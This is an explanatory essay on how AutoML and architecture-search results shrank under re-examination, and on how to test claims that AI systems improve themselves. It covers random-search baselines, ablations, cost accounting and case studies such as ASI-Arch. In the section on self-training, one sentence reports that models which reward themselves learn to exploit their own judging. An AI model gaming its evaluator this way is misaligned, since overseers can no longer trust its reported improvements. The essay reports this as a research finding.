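# Lessons from AutoML's reproducibility failures for judging claims that AI improves itself

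## How automated machine learning works and why its results were re-examined

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses programs to make the design choices in a learning system that engineers would otherwise make by hand, such as how many layers a neural network has, how those layers connect and how fast the network learns. Architecture search, its most ambitious branch, designs whole networks. Between about 2017 and 2020, researchers in this branch reported a series of record results. When other researchers ran simpler searches for comparison, added up the computing time and changed one component at a time, many of the gains shrank, though some held up.

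The episode is relevant to newer claims that an AI system has improved itself or another AI system. Much of the method behind these claims is the same kind of search, except that a language model now does what a much smaller program used to do.

### A search over hyperparameters

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data. A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not adjust, so someone has to choose it beforehand. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues extracted 14 hyperparameters from a script that trains a small language model. One is the depth, or number of layers, which they allowed to range from 4 to 24 (the default is 8). Another is a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and could range from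 0.005 to 0.2 (the default is 0.04). With every setting at its default, the model scores about 0.991 bits per byte, the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better.

Suppose the search covers only those two settings. In random search, a program draws a depth and a learning rate, say 12 and 0.02, trains the model for five minutes, records the score and draws another pair. After a hundred trials it returns the pair with the lowest score. A more elaborate method uses earlier scores to choose the next pair, so if deep networks with small learning rates have done well, it draws more of those. Some trials crash because the network does not fit in the graphics card's memory. Ferreira and colleagues gave those a score of 100, far worse than any real result, to steer the search methods away from such settings. Trying every combination is impractical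 because even five values for each of the 14 settings would give about six billion combinations, which would take one machine some 58,000 years at five minutes each.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, split every such search into three parts:

- The search space is the set of candidates that the search may consider. Here it is the 14 settings and their ranges.
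- The search method is the rule that picks the next candidate. It may be random drawing, an evolutionary rule that alters earlier winners, or a statistical model of which regions look promising.
- The evaluation method is the way each candidate gets its score. The plain way is to train it fully and measure it. Cheaper ways stop training early or reuse weights from other candidates, and they give a rougher estimate.

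Changing any of these can change the final score, so it is a problem when a paper changes two and credits the gain to only one.

Li and Talwalkar treat architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter optimization. Here the settings specify which operation each layer of the network performs and which earlier layers feed into it.

### Two benchmarks and three kinds of data

Most of the early claims rested on two small datasets. One of them, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, sorted into ten classes. Researchers train a network on 50,000 of the pictures and test it on the other 10,000. They report the test error, which is the percentage of test pictures it misclassifies, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to ten pictures.

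Penn Treebank is a small body of English text on which a model predicts each next word. The score is perplexity. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always narrowed the choice to 60 equally likely words, with the right one among them, would have a perplexity of 60. Again lower is better.

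A search needs its data split into three portions. The training data are used to fit each candidate's weights, the validation data to rank the candidates, and the test data to evaluate the winner once, at the end. The test data are necessary because luck partly determines which candidate wins. Among thousands of networks of similar quality, the one that happens to suit the validation images ranks first, and its validation score overstates how good it is. Lindauer and Hutter (2019) point out in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* that selecting on the test set would inflate the published result in the same way.

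Mixing the first two portions also does harm. In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) normally fitted weights on one half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and chose the architecture on the other half, which gave a test error of 2.76%. When they used all the training pictures for both steps, the error rose to 3.56% under one procedure and 4.16% under another. They guess that the architecture overfitted, like any other quantity tuned on the data it is supposed to generalize from.

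### The founding claims of architecture search

The modern wave began with Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), their result drew substantial media attention and revived the field. They used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. For each layer of an image classifier the controller picked a filter height and width (from 1, 3, 5 or 7) and a number of filters from a short list, and it also chose which earlier layers to connect. The program then built that network, trained it and measured its accuracy on 5,000 validation pictures. This accuracy served as a reward. After each batch of $m$ networks, the controller's weights moved in the direction

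$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1)\,(R_k-b),$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the choices that made up network $k$, $R_k$ is its reward and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. In words, choices that led to better networks than usual became more likely.

After the controller had tried 12,800 networks, its best design had a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le, not the controller, then added 40 filters to every layer, which raised the number of weights from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error to the 3.65% reported in the abstract. There they compare it with a human design's 3.74%, a difference of nine test images. A newer human design had already reached 3.46%, though Zoph and Le argue that it used a size-saving trick that theirs did not.

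On Penn Treebank they searched for a recurrent cell, the small unit that a language model of that period applied at each word. About $6\times10^{16}$ cells were possible, and the controller could try 15,000. The best reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous record, but part of the improvement again came from size. The model that scored 62.4 had 54 million weights. A version with 25 million, close to the 24 million of the earlier model, scored 64.0, so roughly two of the 3.6 points came without extra size.

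Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, kept the controller but changed the search space. The researchers set the network's overall layout by hand, and the search designed only two small modules, or cells, which the layout repeats many times. For each of a cell's five blocks, the controller picked two inputs, an operation for each and a way to combine the results. It chose from 13 operations, which the researchers selected because they were already common in human-designed networks. The resulting network, NASNet, had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.40%, averaged over five runs, compared with a previous best of 2.56%.

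That margin is 16 pictures, smaller than the effect of changing the training recipe. Both records used cutout, which blanks out a square of each training picture; without it, the same NASNet had an error of 2.97%. The better evidence for NASNet comes from ImageNet, a much bigger collection of pictures on which nobody had run the search. Stacked into a larger network and trained from scratch on ImageNet, the cell reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published human design, with less computation per picture.

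Both of these searches trained every candidate from scratch, measured it and threw the weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) objected to this waste in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* and introduced a system called ENAS. It treats all the candidates as parts of one large graph, in which each possible operation has a single set of weights. An architecture is a path through the graph, and architectures that use the same operation at the same place also use the same weights, which is called weight sharing. The system alternates between training the shared weights on whatever architectures the controller draws and rewarding the controller for those that do well on validation data. At the end it draws several architectures, scores each on one small batch of validation data and retrains only the top one from scratch. A search took less than 16 hours on one graphics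 card. Pham and colleagues reported an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank (Li and Talwalkar give the published figure as 56.3).

Weight sharing reduces the computation needed for the search but makes the scores less trustworthy. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) explains that the shared weights are a compromise between many architectures, so no single architecture performs at its best. The best design may get mediocre scores throughout the search if it needs unusual weights.

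DARTS, the system of Liu and colleagues, shares weights as well but has no controller. At each connection it runs all the candidate operations at once and adds up their outputs, with a mixing weight for each. Choosing an architecture then becomes a matter of adjusting continuous numbers, which the ordinary gradient methods of neural-network training can do. With $\alpha$ for the mixing weights and $w$ for the network's own weights, the problem is

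$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w,\alpha).$$

Here $L_{val}$ and $L_{train}$ are the errors on validation and training data. Solving the inner problem for every $\alpha$ would take far too long, so the method replaces it with a single training step and alternates between that step and an update to $\alpha$. When the search stops, the method keeps the operations with the largest mixing weights and deletes the rest. Liu and colleagues ran four searches, picked the best cell on validation data and reported 2.76% error on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 55.7 on Penn Treebank. They note that they never used the test set for search or selection.

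### Language models in place of the controller

The present-day counterpart replaces the controller with a language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a person writes a scoring function and a skeleton program with one function left open. In each round, the system takes two earlier versions of that function from a database, favoring high scorers, and places them in a prompt in order of score. The language model writes a new version. The system runs it and discards it if it crashes, runs too long or gives invalid output. Otherwise, it stores the program with its score. To keep variety, the database holds several separate populations. From time to time, the system wipes out the worse half of them and restarts each from a good program in a surviving population.

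One problem they tried was the cap set problem, which is to find as many points as possible in a grid with three values per coordinate so that no three lie on a line. The skeleton adds points one at a time in order of priority, and the language model writes only the rule that sets the priority. With about a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

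*Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor, extends the loop from single functions to programs spread over many files. OpenEvolve is an open-source system built on the same pattern. The human role remains similar. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer gives AlphaEvolve task instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores the results.

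Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is simpler still and is the source of the training script in the example above. According to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* on Garry's List, only three files matter: a fixed file, the training script that a language-model agent edits, and a page of plain-text instructions that the human edits. The agent changes the script, trains the small model for five minutes, checks the score and keeps or discards the change. Ferreira and colleagues cite a score of about 0.978 in under 100 trials.

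All of these systems have the three parts that Li and Talwalkar described:

| Part | Zoph and Le's image search | FunSearch | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | Layer settings and connections from a fixed menu | Any code for the open function in a human-written skeleton | Any edit to the training script |
| Search method | Controller that rewards reshape | Language model shown earlier programs, plus the rules of the database | Agent that edits, then keeps or discards |
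| Evaluation | Accuracy on 5,000 validation pictures | Scoring function that a person wrote | Bits per byte on validation text after five minutes of training |

The older weaknesses can therefore reappear. A well-chosen skeleton may account for most of the result, as a well-chosen menu of operations did. Picking the best of many noisy scores still favours luck; *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes loops in which the score may creep up by chance without real progress. The 0.978 from autoresearch is a validation score, the same measure used to guide the search. The cap set result is more secure because anyone can check all 512 points, regardless of how the search found them. Only a comparison can establish whether the evolutionary loop was needed to find it.

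The likeness is limited because an agent that edits code can change the search space during the search. It can replace the optimizer or invent a new kind of layer, whereas Zoph and Le's controller could only recombine options that people had given it. The agent's feedback can also be more detailed. In *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which uses OpenEvolve to speed up programs for graphics chips, the evaluator returns error logs and timing measurements along with the score.

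A language model also brings knowledge it learned from people, including a great deal of code, so a good edit may be a published trick that the starting script lacked. Zoph and Le's controller, by contrast, started from small random numbers, so any preference it had by the end came from the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reply, for their own case, that a result better than any known one cannot have come straight from the training data. That is a fair answer for the cap set, but it is much weaker for a faster training script, where a familiar trick can produce a real gain.

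The old controller changed with experience because every reward altered its weights. FunSearch instead uses a frozen language model, which stays the same even after a million samples. The collection of programs in the database can keep improving without the model getting any better at proposing them.

### What the re-examinations found wanting

Lindauer and Hutter wrote that, by the end of the decade, several critical papers had made outsiders seriously sceptical of architecture search. The complaints fall into four groups.

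Researchers rarely compared new methods with a properly run simple alternative. When Li and Talwalkar did, random search with early stopping performed about as well as ENAS on both benchmarks, though DARTS still did better.

**Accounting.** Reported search costs often left out part of the work, such as the computing time for choosing among several finished searches.

Papers introduced a new search method together with a new search space or training recipe and did not run ablations to test each separately, so nobody could tell which had produced the gain.

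Most papers reported the best architecture from what was apparently a single search, and other researchers had trouble reproducing the results. Liu and colleagues trained the published ENAS cell in their own code and got a perplexity of 58.6 on Penn Treebank, whereas Pham and colleagues had reported 55.8.

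## Writing down a self-improvement claim so that it can be tested

In Karpathy's autoresearch, a language-model agent edited the training script of a separate, small model, and that model's validation score improved. This description is more exact than "an AI that improves itself" because the process did not change the agent. The improvement was measured only against the starting script.

Anyone who has to judge such a claim can begin by restating it as answers to six questions:

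1. What changed? It may be a model's weights, its architecture, the code around it or the output of a research team.
2. What made the change, and what did people decide along the way?
3. How did the researchers measure the result?
4. What did they compare it with?
5. What did it cost, failed attempts included?
6. Does the gain feed into the next round of improvement?

A blank answer shows where to look next, though the claim may still be true. The measure matters most. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". A claim that doesn't name its evaluator therefore can't be tested. The human share matters too. The risk analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires any claim of autonomous self-improvement to specify how much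 people were involved and where.

### Five kinds of claim

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" are used for very different ambitions. They sort the work by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. When testing a claim, it helps to separate five cases, because each needs different evidence.

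Sometimes an AI tunes another, smaller model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Such a claim needs timings on the same hardware, a check that the trained model is as good as before, and a comparison with what a person or a simple search achieves. Anthropic fixes the correctness checks in advance and estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. If the claim extends to large models, someone has to try the same edits on them.

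An agent may also rewrite its own harness (the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent) while the model's weights stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 and the Self-Improving Coding Agent both do this. The latter revises its own orchestration code and scores higher on benchmarks as a result, according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026). Testing such a claim requires running the old and new harnesses with the same model and budget, on tasks that played no part in the rewriting. If the budgets differ, the new harness may score higher simply because it makes more attempts.

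A model can train on data or rewards that it produced. In 2025 the Absolute Zero system had a language model write coding problems, attempt them and learn from the results, while a program ran the code to check the answers. The final test of such a system needs a grader other than the model. The comparison should be with the same model trained for as long on problems that people wrote, and should cover several rounds of training. Chen and colleagues report that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades where they can't, and that models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judging.

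A company may claim that an AI raises the output of the people building the next model. OpenAI did so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, crediting its Codex models with speeding up the research behind them (quoted in FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, 2026). Testing this claim would require a measure of finished research and comparable projects done without the AI. Counting lines of code is a poor substitute for measuring finished research. Anthropic, where Claude wrote over 80% of the merged code by May 2026, itself warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

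The most ambitious claim is that an AI designs and trains its successor with no human direction. So far, this has only been forecast. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, for example, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a better than 60% chance of it happening by the end of 2028. Supporting the claim would require a log of every human decision, from the choice of goal to the release, and evidence that the successor beats what people could have built with the same computing power. This would establish autonomy for only one generation. To show recursion, the successor would also have to design and train its own successor, and do so better than its predecessor did.

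People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Anthropic's essay uses the training-script result to argue that Claude may eventually build its own successor. The result is relevant, but people chose both the goal and the measure, and the essay concedes that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals.

### ASI-Arch as a worked example

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) present ASI-Arch, a system in which language models design parts of other language models. They call it "the first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and compare its designs to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human players.

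The search is for new linear attention designs. In a standard language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) can draw on all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running memory instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. One agent reads the records of five earlier designs and writes the code for a new one. A second agent trains it and repairs crashes, and a third analyses the results for use in later rounds. The agents can also look up ideas from nearly 100 human papers. Each design's score is the average of its improvement over a baseline in training loss (how badly it predicts text), its improvement on benchmark tests, and a language model's rating of the design.

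The system started from DeltaNet, a human design, and tried 1,773 architectures at about 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The team enlarged about 400 of the 1,350 to 340 million parameters and trained each on a billion tokens. This round produced the 106 architectures described as "state-of-the-art" in the abstract. The team trained only five of them on 15 billion tokens. The two search stages took 20,000 GPU hours.

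In the longer run, the best design averaged 48.51% over eight tests, most of them of common-sense reasoning. The human designs Mamba2, Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet averaged 47.84%, 47.32% and 46.54%. All five finalists beat all three human designs, but more than half of the best design's lead over DeltaNet comes from a single test of yes-or-no questions, on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. Seven of the eight tests had also supplied the benchmark scores in the earlier stages, so they are not independent of the selection.

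The margins may also be partly luck. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates architecture comparisons at academic scale, such as 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The ASI-Arch finalists were about a quarter of that size and were trained on 15% as much text. With hundreds of candidates, some will look good by chance.

The success rate in the first stage is also puzzling. If three quarters of all attempts beat DeltaNet, either the language models were very good at this or beating DeltaNet was easy, and the paper has no random search to help decide between the two. The filter also seems to have let through at least one design that should have failed. SpectralContextMixer, one of the 106 designs, did worse than DeltaNet on both measures at the small scale, with a loss of 5.15 against 4.57, though the results table prints its loss as an improvement.

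Liu, Nan and colleagues also claim the first "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of record designs grew in a straight line with computing time. A search with a constant chance of success on each trial would produce the same line. If the system had been getting better at discovery, the line should have curved upward.

A testable version of the headline would read as follows. Language models that stayed fixed throughout, given DeltaNet, about 100 papers and 20,000 hours of computing, found a linear-attention design that outscores Mamba2 at 340 million parameters, on tests that the search never used, by more than the variation between repeated training runs. The 2025 paper supplies part of what this needs:

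| Question | Supplied | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Attention designs for small language models, all 106 of them public | Evidence at larger sizes |
| What made the change | A description of each agent's role and of the human papers it drew on | An ablation of the system's parts |
| Measure | Text prediction and eight tests | Repeated training runs; a full set of unused tests |
| Comparison | Three human designs trained under identical settings | Random search, or independent sampling from the same language model |
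| Cost | 20,000 hours on graphics processors | The language-model calls; the running speed of the new designs |
| Next round | Records of earlier designs inform later proposals | Any use of a new design to improve the models doing the designing |

The team acknowledges that the paper lacks an ablation and a speed comparison. A later revision has a plainer title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which gives the same count of 1,773 rounds, reports that 105 architectures surpassed DeltaNet, a claim that is much easier to check than one about superintelligence.

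A newer search shows how to strengthen the comparison. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) tested 63 candidates, then trained the winner and three human designs, including successors to Gated DeltaNet, at about 1.3 billion parameters. The winner kept its advantage at that size. Allen-Zhu warns that results at this scale can be noisy, so repeated runs would make the evidence considerably stronger.

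### The dispute over "self"

Liu, Nan and colleagues describe their work as AI self-optimization, although the models that ASI-Arch designed are different from the models that did the designing. Whether "self" is the right word depends on how self-improvement is defined, and there is no agreed definition. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some leading companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into model development, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process.

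Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement requires a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company says it is not there yet. Fortune (2026) describes the goal at OpenAI and other companies as models that build the next generation with "little human intervention", but does not specify how little. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term more loosely, for AI systems that "help train their successors". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, count even the use of AI to curate training data for the next model, and think this is plausibly happening already. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore agree on all the facts.

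Some researchers also require that the improvement last. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires the system to take part in modifying itself, keep the modification and use the revised system for later improvement. ASI-Arch arguably passes this test if the system includes its growing database of experiments, but it fails if the system is only the language models, which never changed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which architecture search is "weak" self-improvement, with diminishing returns inside a fixed framework. "Strong" self-improvement requires that the ability to improve has itself improved, and no deployed system has convincingly met that standard.

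Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and argues that our understanding of what a system can do depends on where we draw its boundaries. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes most of the code, the staff choose the problems and judge the results, and the company pays for the computers. If the next Claude is better, one could say that the model improved itself, that the model and its tools improved themselves, or that a company improved its product.

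Salvaggio also objects that each loop replaces human judgment with an automatic signal that is good only for particular tasks, a problem that no definition will remove. Models can train intensively on code because it is easy to check, but this does not mean they are advancing in the other skills that self-improvement needs.

A self-improvement claim can be tested without first settling what counts as the "self". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the boundary around the whole research system, which may include human researchers. The test is then whether a gain in AI capability leads, after some delay, to more productive research and a more capable successor. A highly autonomous process may contribute little on this measure if its products fail evaluation or never reach the successor. In a research note, researchers at the evaluation group METR (2026) care about recursive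 self-improvement because they want to forecast whether AI capabilities will grow faster than they have so far. That growth rate can be measured without deciding whether Claude or Anthropic deserves the credit.

The same approach works for a small system. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates the question of whether a system acts better from the question of whether its new procedure teaches better, with the same learners and budgets on both sides of each comparison. Both questions can be answered without deciding what the "self" is, but the definition of the system has to stay the same throughout. If a company counts only the model as "the system" when it describes the system's autonomy, but adds several hundred engineers when it describes the gain, no result could count against the claim.

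The wording still affects what people conclude. In a November 2026 video for investors, which Willison transcribed, Anthropic talked of approaching recursive self-improvement, when Claude would find "compute multipliers" (techniques that reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability) entirely by itself. An investor could leave "recursive self-improvement" undefined and ask how many such techniques Claude has found so far, how much computation each one saved, what the search cost and how many Anthropic's staff found over the same period.

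## Comparing with random search and standard tuning methods

Random search is the first control to ask for because it doesn't use earlier results to decide what to try next. When it has the same search space, scoring and computing time as a more sophisticated method, whatever it finds is due to the space, the scoring and the number of attempts. The other method has to beat random search before its results are evidence that it chooses candidates well. The ASI-Arch paper does not include this comparison.

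Random search is also easy to run as a control. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) point out in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that its trials are independent, so a researcher can spread them over many machines, stop at any time, or drop a crashed trial without invalidating the rest. They proposed random search as the baseline for judging adaptive methods.

### How many draws it takes

Suppose that a candidate counts as good if it lies in the best fraction $q$ of the search space. One random draw misses that region with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that at least one of them lands in it is therefore

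$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With 59 random draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of the space. Reaching the best 1%, the target in Bergstra and Bengio's simulations, with the same probability takes 299 draws. These numbers don't depend on the number of hyperparameters or the size of the space.

However, the best 5% of candidates may still be mediocre if only one in a million is very good. The search can also draw a good candidate and fail to select it, because a noisy score may rank a worse one first.

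According to Bergstra and Bengio, good regions are often large because only a few hyperparameters matter much. If only two of the autoresearch script's 14 settings affected the score, and each had a good range covering a tenth of its possible values, a random draw would succeed one time in a hundred, whatever the other twelve were. If all 14 had to be right, the chance would be one in $10^{14}$. The same fact explains why random draws beat a regular grid. When only one of two settings matters, nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three values of that setting, while nine random trials test nine.

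They tested this on eight small image datasets. In 2007, they and three colleagues had used grid search to tune neural networks on the same datasets. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials. A statistical model of the results suggested that between one and four of the seven hyperparameters mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but which others did varied by dataset.

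Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older kind of model with up to 32 hyperparameters. The 2007 team had tuned these largely by hand, averaging 41 trials per dataset and adjusting its plans as results came in. Compared with the hand-tuned models, those Bergstra and Bengio found with 128 random trials were worse on three datasets, equally good on four and better on one. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, had already called random search unreliable for these networks, and got significantly better results with two methods that learn from earlier scores. One of them, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), is now a standard tuning tool. It estimates where good and poor settings lie, and proposes settings that look more like the good ones.

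### Random search against ENAS and DARTS

The early papers on weight sharing compared their methods with only a few random architectures. Li and Talwalkar note that the ENAS paper tested one, and the DARTS paper tested 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. By the formula above, 8 random draws have a 34% chance of including an architecture from the top 5%.

Li and Talwalkar made random search stronger by making each candidate cheaper to judge. They built two versions, both on the DARTS search spaces.

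The first adds early stopping. It trains each randomly drawn architecture for one epoch (one pass through the training data), then repeatedly selects the best quarter and gives them four times as much training, up to 300 epochs. This cut the average training time per architecture from four hours to 19 minutes on CIFAR-10, and from half a day to 9 minutes on Penn Treebank. Two GPU-days (one graphics card running for two days) were enough to try over 300 architectures on Penn Treebank, and nine GPU-days were enough for over 700 on CIFAR-10.

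The second version shares weights as ENAS does, but has no controller. For each batch of training data, the program picks a random architecture and updates the shared weights that architecture uses. After training, it scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and keeps the best. Li and Talwalkar did this four times, retrained the four winners from scratch and took the best one to the final evaluation.

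| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03% (best run 2.85%) | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 0.5 for one search | 2.89% | 0.5 for one search |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 | 2.76% | 5 |
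| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78% | 10 |

On Penn Treebank, random search with early stopping reached a perplexity of 56.4, against the published ENAS result of 56.3. On CIFAR-10, Li and Talwalkar compare a test error of 2.85% for random search with 2.89% for ENAS, but 2.85% is the best of ten training runs of the same architecture, which averaged 3.03%. That architecture was also smaller than the ENAS one, with 2.2 million weights against 4.6 million. It is fair to say that random search did about as well as ENAS, but claiming it did better would depend on picking the best run.

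DARTS beat random search with early stopping on both benchmarks, by about a quarter of a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at least half a point of perplexity on Penn Treebank. This advantage was much smaller than the DARTS paper suggested. The random search baseline in that paper had a perplexity of 59.4, which was 3.7 points worse than DARTS, but 3 of those points disappeared when random search used the same two GPU-days more efficiently.

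DARTS's lead over random search with weight sharing is doubtful. On CIFAR-10 it is less than a tenth of a percentage point, about the size of the variation between training runs. On Penn Treebank, random search was ahead with 55.5, but a second search with new random seeds gave 56.5, which would have put it behind DARTS. Li and Talwalkar also adjusted the settings of random search with weight sharing step by step until it was competitive, and the compute figures in the table leave out the earlier attempts. For CIFAR-10 they describe scoring the random candidates on the test set, which may make the 2.85% slightly too favorable. Random search with early stopping gives a cleaner comparison on tuning, since it ran with its default settings.

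### The same comparison on autoresearch

Random search was a weak baseline on autoresearch, and the standard tuning methods were strong ones. Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods on Karpathy's training script. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one graphics card, in five-minute trials, and ran it with three random seeds. All nine started from Karpathy's default settings. Eight could change only the 14 hyperparameters, within ranges the researchers set by hand.

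Four of the methods use no language model: random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. SMAC uses a collection of decision trees to predict the scores of untried settings. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it repeatedly moves and reshapes towards settings that scored well.

Four of the methods use a language model. Two are versions of a method called LLAMBO, in which the language model takes over predicting scores. The third is a restricted agent that reads the history of trials and proposes new values for the 14 settings. The fourth is the original autoresearch agent, which may rewrite the script in any way.

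The ninth method, Centaur, is a hybrid the researchers designed themselves. CMA-ES proposes a setting for every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model receives that proposal, the centre and shape of CMA-ES's current sampling distribution, the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the proposal, and nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates on the result as if it had proposed the setting itself.

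| Method | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
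| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as in its paper, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, public software version, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Restricted agent, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The scores are bits per byte, so lower is better, and the default settings score about 0.991. Random search achieved about a quarter of TPE's improvement. Every code-editing agent in the table beat random search comfortably, but none beat TPE, which dates from 2011. Anyone who had used random search as the only baseline would have concluded that all the agents search well.

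Random search did so badly partly because it ran out of memory so often, but also because good settings are rare in this space. Across the three seeds, about 1,700 random draws produced nothing close to TPE's average, which suggests that settings that good make up less than 0.2% of the space. The memory failures still left random search with about 250 completed trials per seed, compared with about 280 for TPE. A trial that runs out of memory ends within 30 seconds, so random search had time for 568 trials per seed, while TPE ran 317.

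Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding memory failures matters more than trying varied settings. Their table only partly supports this. SMAC lost 36% of its trials and still came close to TPE, while the restricted agent lost 1% and hardly improved on the defaults. The agent avoided crashes because it stuck to a narrow range of settings from early on.

Some of the differences are too small to rank. Claude Opus 4.6 editing code and TPE are 0.0002 apart, and each has a standard deviation of at least 0.0019, so they are tied. Their tasks were unequal, since the agent could change anything in the script and TPE could change only 14 numbers. If the agent had the better search space, it may have searched it less efficiently, or the extra freedom may have helped little in five-minute training runs.

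The budget counts the time spent training the small model but not the time the language models took to produce their proposals. This favours the methods that use language models, so the results, if anything, understate how well TPE did against them, and Centaur's narrow lead with the 27B model (0.0005) was not measured at equal total time. But the setup also put the language models at a disadvantage, because they had no tools and no access to papers or documentation, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

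Centaur's lead with Opus 4.6 is larger, about 0.003 over TPE. In one run with an open-weight model, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61, and the language model changed it to 64, which suits graphics hardware, and picked an attention pattern that needs less compute. But the hybrid works only if the language model plays a minor role. When the 27B model took over 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone. A Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters did as well in the standard hybrid as the 27B one (0.9766), so much of the benefit may require very little knowledge. A useful further control would replace the small model's overrides with a few fixed rules, such as rounding batch sizes to powers of two.

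### Comparisons with later models

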